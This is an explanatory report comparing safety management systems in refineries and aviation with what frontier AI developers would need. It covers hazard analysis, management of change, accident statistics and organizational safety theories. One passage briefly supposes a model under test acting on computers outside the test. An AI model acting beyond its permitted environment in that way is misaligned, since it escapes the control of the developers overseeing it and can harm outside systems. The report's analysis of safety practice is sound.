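# How well safety management systems built for routine operations fit frontier research organizations

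## What is a safety management system, and what kind of organization was it made for?

A safety management system is an organization's documented, ongoing process for identifying hazards, controlling them, and checking and improving the controls. Refineries, chemical plants, airlines, airports and aircraft factories run such systems, often because the law requires it. The system consists mostly of assigned duties, such as documenting how a plant works, looking for what could go wrong, testing relief valves and approving changes. The standard guide in aviation is the *Safety Management Manual* (2018) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel.

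Safety management systems developed in industries that repeat the same work many times. Whether they can also govern research is a newer question, and a pressing one for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Any answer depends on how the systems work in the industries where they developed.

### The working cycle in a refinery

A distillation column is a tall vessel in which heat separates crude oil into fuels. A 1992 US federal rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers the column because it holds more than 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid. Few laboratories hold enough for the rule to apply. Inspectors working from AKOSH's *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (2024), Alaska's adoption of the federal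 enforcement manual, do not consider how likely a release is.

The refinery begins by describing the column. Its file must contain the toxicity and reactivity of the chemicals, a flow diagram, the largest amount the unit should hold, drawings of the pipes and instruments, the design of the relief system, and safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. Together these make up the baseline, which is the described and approved state of a system against which people judge changes.

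Next, a team looks for hazards. It must include someone who knows this particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. One common method, the hazard and operability study, takes the drawings section by section and asks what would follow from too much flow, too little, or flow the wrong way. Suppose the team asks what happens if the cooling water stops. Vapour no longer condenses, pressure climbs, and the column could rupture. (Federal guidance attached to the rule warns that a simpler method, the checklist, works well for a very stable process and less well for one that people keep altering, because the list may miss the latest alteration.)

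The team then chooses controls based on its answer. The refinery installs a high-pressure alarm and a valve that vents the column to a flare, writes an emergency shutdown procedure, and trains operators to carry it out. It also installs sprinklers and dikes in case the chemicals escape anyway, and prepares an evacuation plan in case those fail too.

The next step is monitoring. Technicians test the relief valve at set intervals and record the date, the serial number and the result. If an incident could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release, the refinery must start investigating within 48 hours, even if nobody was hurt. At least every three years, it audits whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures are adequate, and it must document its response to each finding. At least every five years, a team checks that the hazard analysis still matches the column. The refinery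 uses what it learns from the audits and investigations to add controls and correct the file.

That is most of what the 1992 standard requires. The rest of its fourteen headings cover consulting employees, managing contractors, issuing permits for welding near the process, conducting a review before startup, and giving people access to the trade secrets they need for safety work.

Aviation arranges similar duties differently. ICAO divides a safety management system into four components and twelve elements, which correspond roughly to the refinery rule as follows.

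| ICAO component | Its elements | Nearest counterpart in the 1992 US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment; accountability; key safety staff; emergency planning; documentation | Emergency plan and written records; no paragraph on executive accountability |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; risk assessment and mitigation | Process hazard analysis and the controls that follow from it |
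| Safety assurance | Performance monitoring; management of change; continuous improvement | Equipment tests, management of change, incident investigation, audits |
| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication | Training, with a refresher at least every three years; employee access to hazard analyses |

The first row has an empty cell because ICAO calls for a single, identifiable executive who answers for the system's performance, while the refinery rule places its duties on "the employer".

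An airline's cycle relies more on reports and flight data than on valve tests. *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives an example in which an airline's pilots notice that landings at one airport have become harder. Each pilot might dismiss the problem, but the system encourages them to report it. Several reports reach the same manager, who starts a risk assessment, and the airline warns the airport.

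*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2024) explains that regulators and manufacturers put an aircraft through rigorous hazard analysis during certification, before an airline buys it. The airline's own risk management therefore mostly extends that work and identifies what to monitor. The most active part of the airline's system is assurance, or checking. Flight recorders log airspeed, control inputs and engine settings, and analysts flag readings outside set bounds. Staff also submit confidential reports; NASA's national reporting scheme alone received more than 106,000 in 2023. The system suits an operator with approved equipment, many similar flights, and a steady supply of small warnings. The National Academies committee doubted that it would work as well in unfamiliar conditions, because traditional data and criteria may miss critical concerns when the technology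 changes fundamentally; an electric aircraft, for example, has no fuel flow to record.

### Management of change

Management of change requires a safety review before anyone departs from the baseline. In the refinery it covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except for "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn steel valve for another that meets the specification without a review, but needs one to install a brass valve where the design calls for steel.

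Before any change, the refinery must consider the change's technical basis, its effects on safety, health and operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. After the change, the refinery updates the file and trains the workers concerned before restarting the affected part. Running the column outside its written temperature or pressure limits also counts as a change, even if nobody touches the hardware.

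Temporary changes need the closest scrutiny. According to the guidance attached to the rule, they have caused a number of catastrophes and should have a time limit so that they do not become permanent. The textbook case is the Flixborough chemical works in England. In 1974 its staff removed a cracked reactor from a line of six and bridged the gap with a makeshift pipe, without working out whether the assembly could bear the strain. About two months later it gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people.

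ICAO asks airlines and airports for much the same, in six steps: define the change, work out whom and what it affects, identify the hazards, plan the work, have the responsible person sign it off, and decide how to check the result. According to ICAO's manual, small changes often go unnoticed one at a time, though their cumulative effect can be considerable, and daily practice tends to drift from what designers imagined. A review procedure misses both unless somebody recognizes them as changes.

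The refinery guidance lists "experimentation" and "new product development" among the things that can alter a process, alongside new raw materials and a different catalyst, so they call for review. That is sensible for a refinery, where an experiment interrupts the work, but experiments are the normal work of a research organization.

### From chemical plants to aircraft makers

Flixborough and the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, led the European Economic Community to adopt the Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents. In 1984 a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the document with which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, issued its process safety standard. After the leak, OSHA inspected American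 users of the same chemical and found that its existing standards covered routine daily exposure and, in some cases, emergencies such as spills, but did not set out precautions to prevent a large release.

OSHA's report on a programme of special inspections in the chemical industry argued against relying on more rules about equipment, because such standards "tend to freeze technology". It recommended rules about how companies manage chemical production as a whole. The regulator turned to management partly so that technology could keep changing, which matters for research. In 1989, another explosion, at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas, killed 24 people. In 1990 Congress ordered a standard and listed fourteen things it had to contain, including management of change. OSHA issued the final rule in February 1992.

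Offshore oil followed a similar course after the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 men. A night crew had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to show the regulator that their platforms were safe and their management systems adequate.

Aviation adopted safety management systems later. ICAO's international framework became a separate annex to the civil aviation convention in 2013, and in 2015 the FAA required scheduled airlines to have them, which all did by 2018. For aircraft makers, they remained mostly voluntary. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress extended the requirement to companies that both design and build aircraft. FAA (2024) carried this out, added charter airlines and air tour operators,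 and gave companies between one and three years to comply. From 26 November 2026, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the framework to certified heliports and companies that fly drones internationally. Outside transport and chemicals, the US Department of Energy put its national laboratories under a system of this kind in the 1990s.

The evidence for the benefit is thinner than this history might suggest. The FAA counted 215 accidents among commuter and charter operators from 2015 to 2019, and judged that a safety management system could have mitigated 35 of the accidents that caused death or serious injury. It made that judgement in hindsight, and it was the agency proposing the rule. The FAA put the cost at $47.4 million a year but did not quantify the benefits, and it called the reports of improvement from companies that had volunteered anecdotal.

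### Certificates and safety cases

A safety management system applies to an organization, while certification applies to a product. When the FAA grants a type certificate, it finds that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the required standards. Another FAA example shows why a company may need both. A technician unknowingly assembles aircraft with a factory tool that is out of calibration. The approved design is still sound, but the aircraft have a fault in their flight controls. Pilots notice small, repeated problems, and the airline reports them. The manufacturer then traces the tool, fixes its calibration procedure and finds the aircraft already delivered. The type certificate could not have revealed any of these problems, and a factory with an excellent reporting culture could still build a bad design exactly as specified.

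A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer can reject its conclusion. For example, an offshore operator might argue that a given platform can process gas with people living on board because the fire walls will hold for longer than the crew needs to leave. The management system supplies some of the evidence, such as inspection records and evacuation drill results, but having one does not establish the conclusion. A company can pass every audit of its procedures without ever having to argue that what it is about to do is acceptable.

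### Danger to the worker, from the process, and from the thing produced

Industrial safety rules already separate everyday injuries, such as a refinery worker falling from a ladder, from major accidents, such as a distillation column exploding. An organization can have an excellent record on everyday injuries and know very little about its risk of a major accident. OSHA wrote its 1992 rule because attention to everyday hazards had not prevented explosions. Aviation rules make the distinction explicit. ICAO leaves the welfare of people at work to other authorities, and the FAA's rule does not require an airline's system to cover slips and falls on company property.

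A third danger comes from the organization's products. For a refinery this adds modestly to the other dangers, because the way petrol burns is already well understood. For an aircraft maker it is the main concern, and since 2024 US law has required the safety management system to cover it. But the duty applies to companies that hold or license a type certificate, so each aircraft can be compared with an approved design.

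Research can produce things for which no such comparison exists. A research-output hazard is a danger that comes from what research produces, such as a new organism, vehicle or model, and not only from how the work is done. A laboratory that alters a virus can protect its technicians, maintain its air filters and follow every procedure, and still produce a strain more dangerous than the original.

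Frontier AI developers face all three dangers, though in unusual proportions. An electrician in a data centre can get a shock. The process can go wrong when an intruder steals the file that holds a trained model, or when a model under test acts on computers outside the test. A finished model may be able to help someone break into a hospital's network or make a weapon. Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, so they have to do some of the work before they can complete the description with which a refinery starts its cycle. The line between process and product is also less firm than in a factory, because a model that can use a computer may cause harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

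## What does a safety management system assume about the work it governs?

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a refinery to finish compiling written information about a process before analysing its hazards, so the refinery must be able to describe the work before it does almost anything else. Neither the refinery rule nor the FAA's aviation rule states its assumptions, but many of their requirements would make no sense without them. The table groups these assumptions under five headings chosen for this report, though other readers might group them differently.

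| Assumption | Requirements that rely on it | What stops working without it |
|---|---|---|
| Described work: people can write down what they are going to do | Process file, operating procedures, audits | Hazard analysis has no subject, and auditors have nothing to compare practice with |
| Known hazards: people can foresee how the work might cause harm | Hazard analysis, risk assessment | Controls and alarms cover only the dangers somebody thought of |
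| Stable baseline: the approved state lasts long enough to compare things with | Management of change, five-yearly review of the hazard analysis | Reviewers cannot tell a change from ordinary work |
| Frequent feedback: similar events happen many times | Equipment tests, performance monitoring | Indicators cannot separate a safe organization from a lucky one |
| Recoverable failure: after an accident, people can still put things right | Incident investigation, emergency plans | Lessons arrive too late for anyone to use |

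### Describing the work and foreseeing the harm

An error in the description passes into every later step. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, documented an example at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia. A tank there collected half-reacted plastic whenever other equipment failed during a start-up or shutdown. In March 2001, a troubled start-up sent it an unusually large amount. The plastic gave off gas, foamed into the connecting pipes and hardened, plugging the vent. About twelve hours later, workers tried to open the cover, which blew off and killed three of them. The plant's file did not adequately explain the tank's design basis or how it worked, and the CSB also judged the hazard analyses of the tank inadequate.

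The refinery rule also requires the company to certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate. That is reasonable for a procedure that will still be in use next year, but many experiments are over in a week.

The aviation rule's definitions depend on foresight. The FAA defines a hazard as a condition or object that "could foreseeably" cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as a composite of predicted severity and predicted likelihood. A company must decide what risk it will accept and, before adopting a control, judge whether the control will reduce the risk to that level. Each of these steps needs someone who can make the prediction. In a refinery, the hazard analysis team can consult chemical data, earlier incidents and a colleague who has worked with that particular process, but no colleague has that experience when the process is the first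 of its kind.

Monitoring usually has the same gap, because analysts watch for the hazards identified in the hazard analysis. The National Academies committee observed that flagging flight data outside set bounds suits phenomena understood well enough that a high or low reading corresponds to a known danger.

There are ways to search for unknown dangers. In 2008, NASA research showed that an algorithm could learn the normal order of pilots' button presses from thousands of flights and then flag unusual sequences. It flagged a pilot who had pressed the autopilot switch repeatedly at 16 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute before landing, a case nobody had listed in advance. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about what the autopilot was doing. But the method worked only because thousands of ordinary flights had shown what normal looked like. An organization can therefore use plentiful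 feedback to make up for some missing foresight, but not if it is short of feedback too.

### How much a clean record proves

Refineries set their inspection intervals from manufacturers' advice and their own operating experience. When a pipe's corrosion rate is unknown, the guidance recommends inspecting it at the maximum frequency. This is a sound approach to uncertainty as long as there is something that can be inspected repeatedly.

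The more often an operation is repeated without an accident, the lower the upper bound on its accident rate. If each trial independently carries the same chance *p* of an accident, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the accident rate after *n* accident-free trials is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

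According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal. If a particular kind of accident did not happen in 30 million flights, the rule puts its rate below about 1 in 10 million. For an AI developer that has released 20 models without a disaster, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15% per release (the exact figure is 14%). If each release carried a 5% chance of disaster, the developer would get through all 20 without one about 36% of the time. It would need about 300 releases without a disaster to bring the bound down to 1%. The Space Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster supported a bound of only about 12%.

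The true risk may be far lower than the upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. The developer's record can't show that its releases are safe, though it doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Evidence of safety has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of the model or an argument about its safeguards.

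Even 15% is too generous, because model releases are not independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. Tomorrow's flight will be much like yesterday's, but a new model can usually do more than the one before it, so the harmless release of a weaker model is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. Models from one developer also share data, training methods and safeguards. A flaw in any of these could be present in all 20 models, and the releases would then amount to far fewer separate tests. A flight ends when the aircraft lands, but people go on using a model for months, so some of the 20 trials may not have finished. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical treatments, recommends asking of any record of zero harm how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. A developer that cannot see most of what its users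 do with a model would struggle to show that it had looked thoroughly.

The rule also applies to subgroups. When an airline buys a new type of aircraft, its millions of earlier flights provide no evidence about faults found only in that type, so the count for those faults starts again from zero.

Even airlines, with all their flights, have too few accidents to manage safety just by counting them. IATA counted 54 accidents in 2024 and 51 in 2025, but chance alone moves a yearly count of that size by about seven in either direction. This is one reason airlines rely on flight data and staff reports, which arrive in the thousands. US carriers also pool their data. The National Academies say this arrangement took more than 15 years to build because of the trust, policies and formats it needed. An organization with few trials could also count small warnings, or pool them with its competitors, but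 it would need enough prior knowledge of the hazard to know which small events tend to come before large ones.

### Changes that nobody made

Under management of change, a review starts when somebody proposes to alter an input to the work, such as the equipment, materials, procedure or staffing. A laboratory could follow its approved protocol, with the approved strain and its usual staff, and still produce a virus that spreads more easily than the one it started with. The hazard would then be quite different, but no review would start because nobody had proposed a change.

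A hazard can also build up for weeks in a chemical plant without any step that looks like a change. In 2002, staff at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, shut down a distillation column and believed they had isolated it. They left 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes, inside. Steam leaked through the closed valves and heated the liquid until it decomposed. In October, five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the lack of an effective system for evaluating hazards and sharing safety information.

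Operating limits narrow this gap, because running a process outside its written limits counts as a change. The CSB advises plants to define safe limits for conditions, variables and activities, and to train people to recognize significant departures so that they can start a review themselves. A monitored temperature limit might have caught the problem in the Pascagoula column. But somebody has to choose in advance which variables need a limit.

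The aviation rule goes further. The FAA requires a company to carry out risk management when it introduces or revises a system or develops a procedure, and also when its monitoring finds a new hazard or a control that does not work. An airline that learns something alarming from ordinary flights therefore has a duty to act, even if it has changed nothing. This is an exception to the general point, but it depends on the airline's monitoring to detect the problem.

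Constant change creates a separate difficulty. If each week's work differs from the last, an organization can review all of it, which is slow, or classify most of it as routine, which makes the review procedure meaningless. The refinery guidance partly addresses this for plants that make custom batches. A company may analyse one representative batch, as long as the ingredient ratios vary only slightly and it has documented the chemistry across the full range. That range in effect becomes its baseline. Research that stays within a well-understood range could use the same approach. However, a developer that trains a model with far more computing power knows exactly how much it has changed the input but may have little idea how much the model's abilities will change.

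### Living through the lesson

According to the refinery guidance, companies investigate incidents to learn from them and avoid repeating mistakes. That only helps if the damage ends and someone is left to act on the findings. Flixborough, Bhopal and the Phillips explosion were catastrophes for the people in and around the plants, but they were recoverable in the narrow sense that the accidents ended, investigators examined what was left, and other companies had to change how they worked.

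Emergency planning also assumes that people can stop a hazard once it starts. Refinery procedures must name the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for carrying it out. Operators can shut down a refinery by closing valves, but there is no equivalent for a virus that is already spreading through a city or a model file that strangers have copied.

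Companies also investigate near misses and minor problems, so they can learn before a disaster happens. This is probably the most useful protection against an unrecoverable failure, if a smaller version happens first and somebody recognizes it. Even then, the company may not act on it. Members of the National Academies committee knew of organizations that had followed the FAA's criteria exactly, including collecting data, but showed no visible sign of using the results to change anything.

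### How routine is a refinery?

Refineries are less routine than the contrast so far suggests, because they also start up, shut down, break and undergo repairs. In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (2017), the insurance risk engineers Jarvis and Goddard looked at what plants were doing when 100 fires and explosions occurred at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015. Each loss cost more than $50 million. They separated losses that began when corroded metal or a joint gave way from all the others.

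| What the plant was doing | Failures of pipes, vessels or joints (43 losses) | All other causes (57 losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 72% | 9% |
| Maintenance | 2% | 28% |
| Infrequent work, such as start-up or switching equipment | 19% | 39% |
| Abnormal or unplanned conditions | 7% | 24% |

About 36 of the 100 losses that Jarvis and Goddard studied happened in normal operation, and 19 happened during start-up. Most of the corrosion losses happened in normal operation, but fewer than one in ten of the others did. Jarvis and Goddard relied on engineering judgement to assign causes. They did not measure how many hours plants spend in each state, so their figures are shares of losses, not rates. The CSB's digest repeats an industry body's estimate that incidents happen five times more often in start-up than in normal running. That is closer to a rate, but it goes back to insurance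 data from 1992. The digest also cites a 2010 study in which half of refining incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

Physical conditions explain some of this. In eight of the corrosion and joint failures, changing conditions during start-up exposed weaknesses that had gone unnoticed in steady running. But the safety system also seems to have contributed. Jarvis and Goddard judged that better hazard analysis could have helped prevent 33 of the 57 losses from other causes, while better management of change could have helped prevent nine. Hazard analysis fell short in plants that handle well-known chemicals, so an organization working with new materials should not expect it to do better.

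The refinery rule also provides for non-routine work. It requires written steps for first start-up, temporary operation, emergency shutdown and restart, and a safety review before a new or significantly modified plant receives hazardous chemicals. Plants have often failed to use these procedures and reviews. When Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia in 2008, with a new control system and a replacement pressure vessel, it had not applied its standard pre-start-up review to the control system project. The equipment had not been tested and calibrated, and operators were inadequately trained on the new controls. A runaway reaction burst the vessel, and two people died. The CSB concluded that effective process safety management could have prevented this accident and the ones at Augusta and Pascagoula.

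Plant start-ups are rare, but engineers can describe them in advance because they know the state the plant should reach and roughly what can go wrong on the way. Much research can also be described in advance, including the hundredth use of a familiar instrument. A safety management system's assumptions fail when nobody can predict what the work will produce, however often people do it. Safety researchers such as Gudela Grote and René Amalberti have built theories around how much uncertainty an organization faces.

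### New kinds of aircraft

Airlines regularly adopt new aircraft without much strain on their safety management systems, since a new airliner is mostly a variation on older ones and regulators can extend what they know. The National Academies committee reserved the term "transformative" for changes so novel that nobody can extrapolate their effect on safety from current data and methods. Although aviation had decades of records and an unusually good safety history, the committee found gaps in the data and analysis needed to predict new hazards from such changes. It also found no systematic, rigorous and widely documented method for identifying the risks of novel flight rules, such as those that pilotless aircraft might need.

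The FAA has ways to handle novelty, but they are slow. Its engine standards date from 1965 and assume that engines burn fuel. According to the National Academies, the manufacturer Safran applied in 2020 to certify an electric motor for small aircraft, and in 2024 the FAA was still consulting on special requirements, partly because high-voltage parts bring dangers that turbine and piston engines do not have. In 2001, the FAA first certified a system that combines sensor images with flight information to show pilots the runway in poor visibility. It issued a rule in 2016 that let pilots use such systems for landing without special approval, and the rule's amendments took full effect in 2018.

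The committee's preferred remedy was to write standards about performance instead of equipment. A prescriptive rule might require an emergency exit big enough to admit an ellipse of 19 by 26 inches, while a performance rule would require a design that allows rapid and safe evacuation. Manufacturers can then meet the rule with a new design. Navigation already works this way, since approval depends on how precisely an aircraft can fix its position, whatever equipment it uses. Regulators still need to know what a design is for, and they can set a standard for exits or navigation because everyone agrees on what those have to do.

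Feedback is harder to arrange. In May 2021 an operator asked the FAA for exemptions to carry paid cargo in an aircraft that its autopilot and a ground operator would normally control, with a safety pilot on board. The operator argued that collecting all its safety data on unpaid flights would cost too much and that the data might not represent commercial work. The FAA refused in June 2022. The committee did not have the data to judge the case, but it thought the dispute raised a key question about any transformative technology, which is how an operator can gain enough realistic experience to win approval when it needs approval to gain that experience.

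## Do safety researchers think one approach suits every organization?

Many well-known theories of safety list the qualities of a safe organization, such as a culture in which staff report problems freely, and imply that a fishing boat and a nuclear plant need the same ones. Since about 2012, some researchers have argued that the right approach depends on how much an organization can know about its work in advance. If they are right, a system that suits refineries and airlines could be wrong for a laboratory even if the laboratory ran it well. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, thinks instead that one engineering method suits every organization, although the controls it produces will differ between organizations.

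### Reducing, absorbing or creating uncertainty

Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zurich, defines uncertainty as not knowing for sure because information is missing or ambiguous. An organization can reduce uncertainty with standard procedures, automation and central control, as a refinery does when it sets operating limits. It can absorb uncertainty by accepting that surprises will come and giving the people closest to them enough authority and information to recover. It can also create uncertainty by letting people experiment within limits.

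Creating uncertainty can improve safety, because innovation can lead to safer ways of working and some variety stops people in very routine jobs from becoming complacent. Creating uncertainty is also a large part of a researcher's job.

Grote sorts work by its demand for stability, meaning predictable and reliable performance, and its demand for flexibility, meaning quick adaptation to change. Each demand can be high or low, and a surgical team may meet all four combinations:

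- **A routine operation** needs high stability and low flexibility. Equipment and standard procedures do most of the coordinating, so the team needs little leadership or discussion.
- **A complex emergency operation** needs both. The team relies on firm direction and strong shared habits, but members also have to take over parts of the lead as things change.
- **Trying out a new operating technology** needs low stability and high flexibility. Members adjust to one another and share the lead, so that the team can use everyone's knowledge.
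- **A debriefing** needs little of either. People talk over what happened without much formal leadership.

A refinery-style safety management system helps most with routine operations. Research looks more like trying out a new technology, but that comparison understates the demands of dangerous research. Grote also argues that work that endangers other people needs more stability, especially when the risk is very high, and that it needs flexibility too when nobody can fully predict it. By that reasoning, an experiment that might produce a more dangerous virus belongs with emergency operations, where coordination is hardest. Hazards to the laboratory's own staff tend to be more predictable, so fixed rules about goggles and gloves suit them.

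Grote built this scheme from earlier studies of teams and organizations, not from a comparison of accident rates, so it is more useful for describing what a team needs than for predicting how safe it will be.

### Three models of safety

Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, sort trades into three models by how they deal with risk. They wrote mainly for hospitals but took many examples from other fields.

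| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Embrace it | Manage it | Avoid it |
| Example trades | Deep-sea fishing, wartime military, trauma care | Merchant shipping, firefighting, oil industry, scheduled surgery | Airlines, nuclear power, railways, blood transfusion |
| Who holds authority | Individual experts | The team | Regulators and supervisors |
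| How people train | Working beside experienced colleagues | Rehearsing flexible routines together | Practising set procedures for normal work and emergencies |
| Rough accident risk | Towards 1 in 100 | In between | Towards 1 in 1,000,000 |

The accident risks are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because a climb, a voyage and a flight expose people to danger for very different lengths of time. The table puts the oil industry and the airlines in different columns, although both use safety management systems, so the same kind of system can support more than one way of handling risk.

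People in the ultra-adaptive trades do care about safety. Fishing skippers take a small core of safety procedures very seriously, and they would like better anti-collision equipment, partly because it would let them trawl more freely in bad weather. But they choose to go out in dangerous conditions because that is when they can catch the most profitable fish. Commercial aviation avoids dangerous conditions, as when authorities grounded aircraft across Europe after an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010.

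Vincent and Amalberti argue that the ultra-safe model works only under strong constraints on risky activity. An airline can keep crews away from unusual dangers, which lets it list the possible emergencies and rehearse each one. A laboratory cannot write such a list for an experiment whose result nobody knows. It could match an airline's safety only by refusing many of the experiments it exists to do.

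Vincent and Amalberti also claim that the best and worst operators within any one model differ by a factor of about ten. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary about fourfold between French ship owners and about ninefold worldwide. In airline figures from 2011, the accident rate was 0.63 per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African countries, a factor of 12. Those figures compare whole regions with different airports, regulators and budgets, so the gap is not a clean measure of how well the airlines manage safety. For the high-reliability model, they assert the same spread without giving figures.

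If the tenfold limit is roughly right, an organization with an accident risk of 1 in 100 could become the best of its kind and still have a risk of about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the ultra-safe figure. To do much better, it would have to change models, which usually requires a more stable environment and means giving up some flexibility. Vincent and Amalberti say that industries seldom make this change on their own. Chemical companies made it after the Seveso accident, under pressure from European law.

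An activity can also move from one safety model to another as people come to understand it. Early transplant surgery was highly experimental, but some units that perform only cataract or hernia operations now get very consistent results, partly because they choose their patients carefully. A research organization may benefit less from this shift, because it tends to hand over a technique once it becomes routine and start on something new.

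### Can an organization be centralized and decentralized at once?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He developed his view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and based it on two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in.

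*HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) describes a dilemma for systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for people to work out a response, so they need to follow a plan set by a central authority. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate, because nobody at the centre could have planned for what they are seeing. A system with both properties needs central and local control at the same time. Perrow thought no organization could manage that in the long run, so he called serious accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that the system's structure makes them inevitable.

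Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow used the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, an essay he wrote after the Fukushima disaster, Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe but separate failures still combine and cascade. He thought people could have prevented both Chernobyl and Fukushima. He still wanted society to abandon systems with catastrophic potential, such as existing nuclear plants, if nobody could break them into smaller units. For other systems, Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities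 of Complexity*, recommended dividing them into units joined by monitored links, even if this made them somewhat less efficient.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow with studies of US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which all seemed dangerous and complicated but had few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations and argued that an organization can change how it makes decisions as conditions change. *Organizing for Reliability* describes "different authority structures for normal, high tempo, and emergency times". On a carrier, the navy's chain of command governs ordinary work, but even the lowest-ranked sailor can call off a landing.

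Karl Weick and others later listed the habits such organizations share, including a preoccupation with failure and a willingness to let the person who knows most make the decision. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia used these ideas.

Haavik and colleagues say the argument between the two camps ended in deadlock, and suggest that the two sides may have been talking about different kinds of organization. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make that case in detail in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor can safely call off a landing because the air around the ship is usually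 empty. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

The organizations in these studies also had unusual advantages. La Porte and a colleague wrote that the organizations' staff worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and relatively stable processes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay flights in bad weather without much consequence, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. Leveson and colleagues also object that the researchers chose organizations because they had good records. Without comparing them with organizations that had bad records, nobody can tell which habits produced the good ones. This seems to me the most damaging objection to copying those habits in research, where knowledge is incomplete by definition.

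Some evidence suggests that the habits can appear in less routine work. For *Responding to project uncertainty*, Saunders, Gale and Sherry interviewed 30 people managing nine British-led nuclear and aerospace projects, such as building a nuclear plant or developing part of a new airliner. They asked about moments of uncertainty and never mentioned high-reliability theory. They found many of the habits the theory describes in the 47 accounts, including open disagreement and a refusal to follow processes too rigidly. But the habits were often fragile and depended on a few individuals. None of the projects had finished, and the researchers did not test whether the habits made the projects safer.

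### Safety as a control problem

Leveson starts from the losses an organization wants to prevent. Engineers identify the system states that could lead to those losses, set constraints that keep the system out of those states, and decide who or what will enforce each constraint. For example, a constraint might require the power to be off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. An accident means the controls failed to enforce a constraint, even if every part worked as specified.

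The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, shows how that can happen. When its legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief, normal signal. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had planned for how they would interact. This is why Leveson separates safety from reliability, and why she thinks high-reliability theory is mistaken, starting with its name.

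In Leveson's theory, anyone who controls part of a system needs feedback to maintain an accurate picture of its current state. Leveson's *Safety-III* describes a hospital that began performing a new kind of operation. The patient needed a drug beforehand that nurses had never given in similar cases. Nobody told the nurse, the electronic record did not assign the task, and everyone assumed that somebody else had done it. An investigation looking for a culprit would blame the nurse, while one using Leveson's method would examine the handover procedure, the record system and the way the hospital introduced new work.

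Even without a long accident record, engineers can look for dangerous states before anyone operates a system and, ideally, design the danger out. Hospitals, for example, can use different connectors on oxygen and medicine tubes so that staff cannot join the wrong ones. Warning labels are weaker controls, as are ways to spot and reverse the mistake. An organization doing something for the first time can choose among these controls on its first day, before it has any data for applying the "rule of three."

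Leveson distrusts good safety records because she thinks success breeds overconfidence. Clinics used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a patient to receive a massive overdose. She argues that people learn more from failures or carefully designed experiments than from success.

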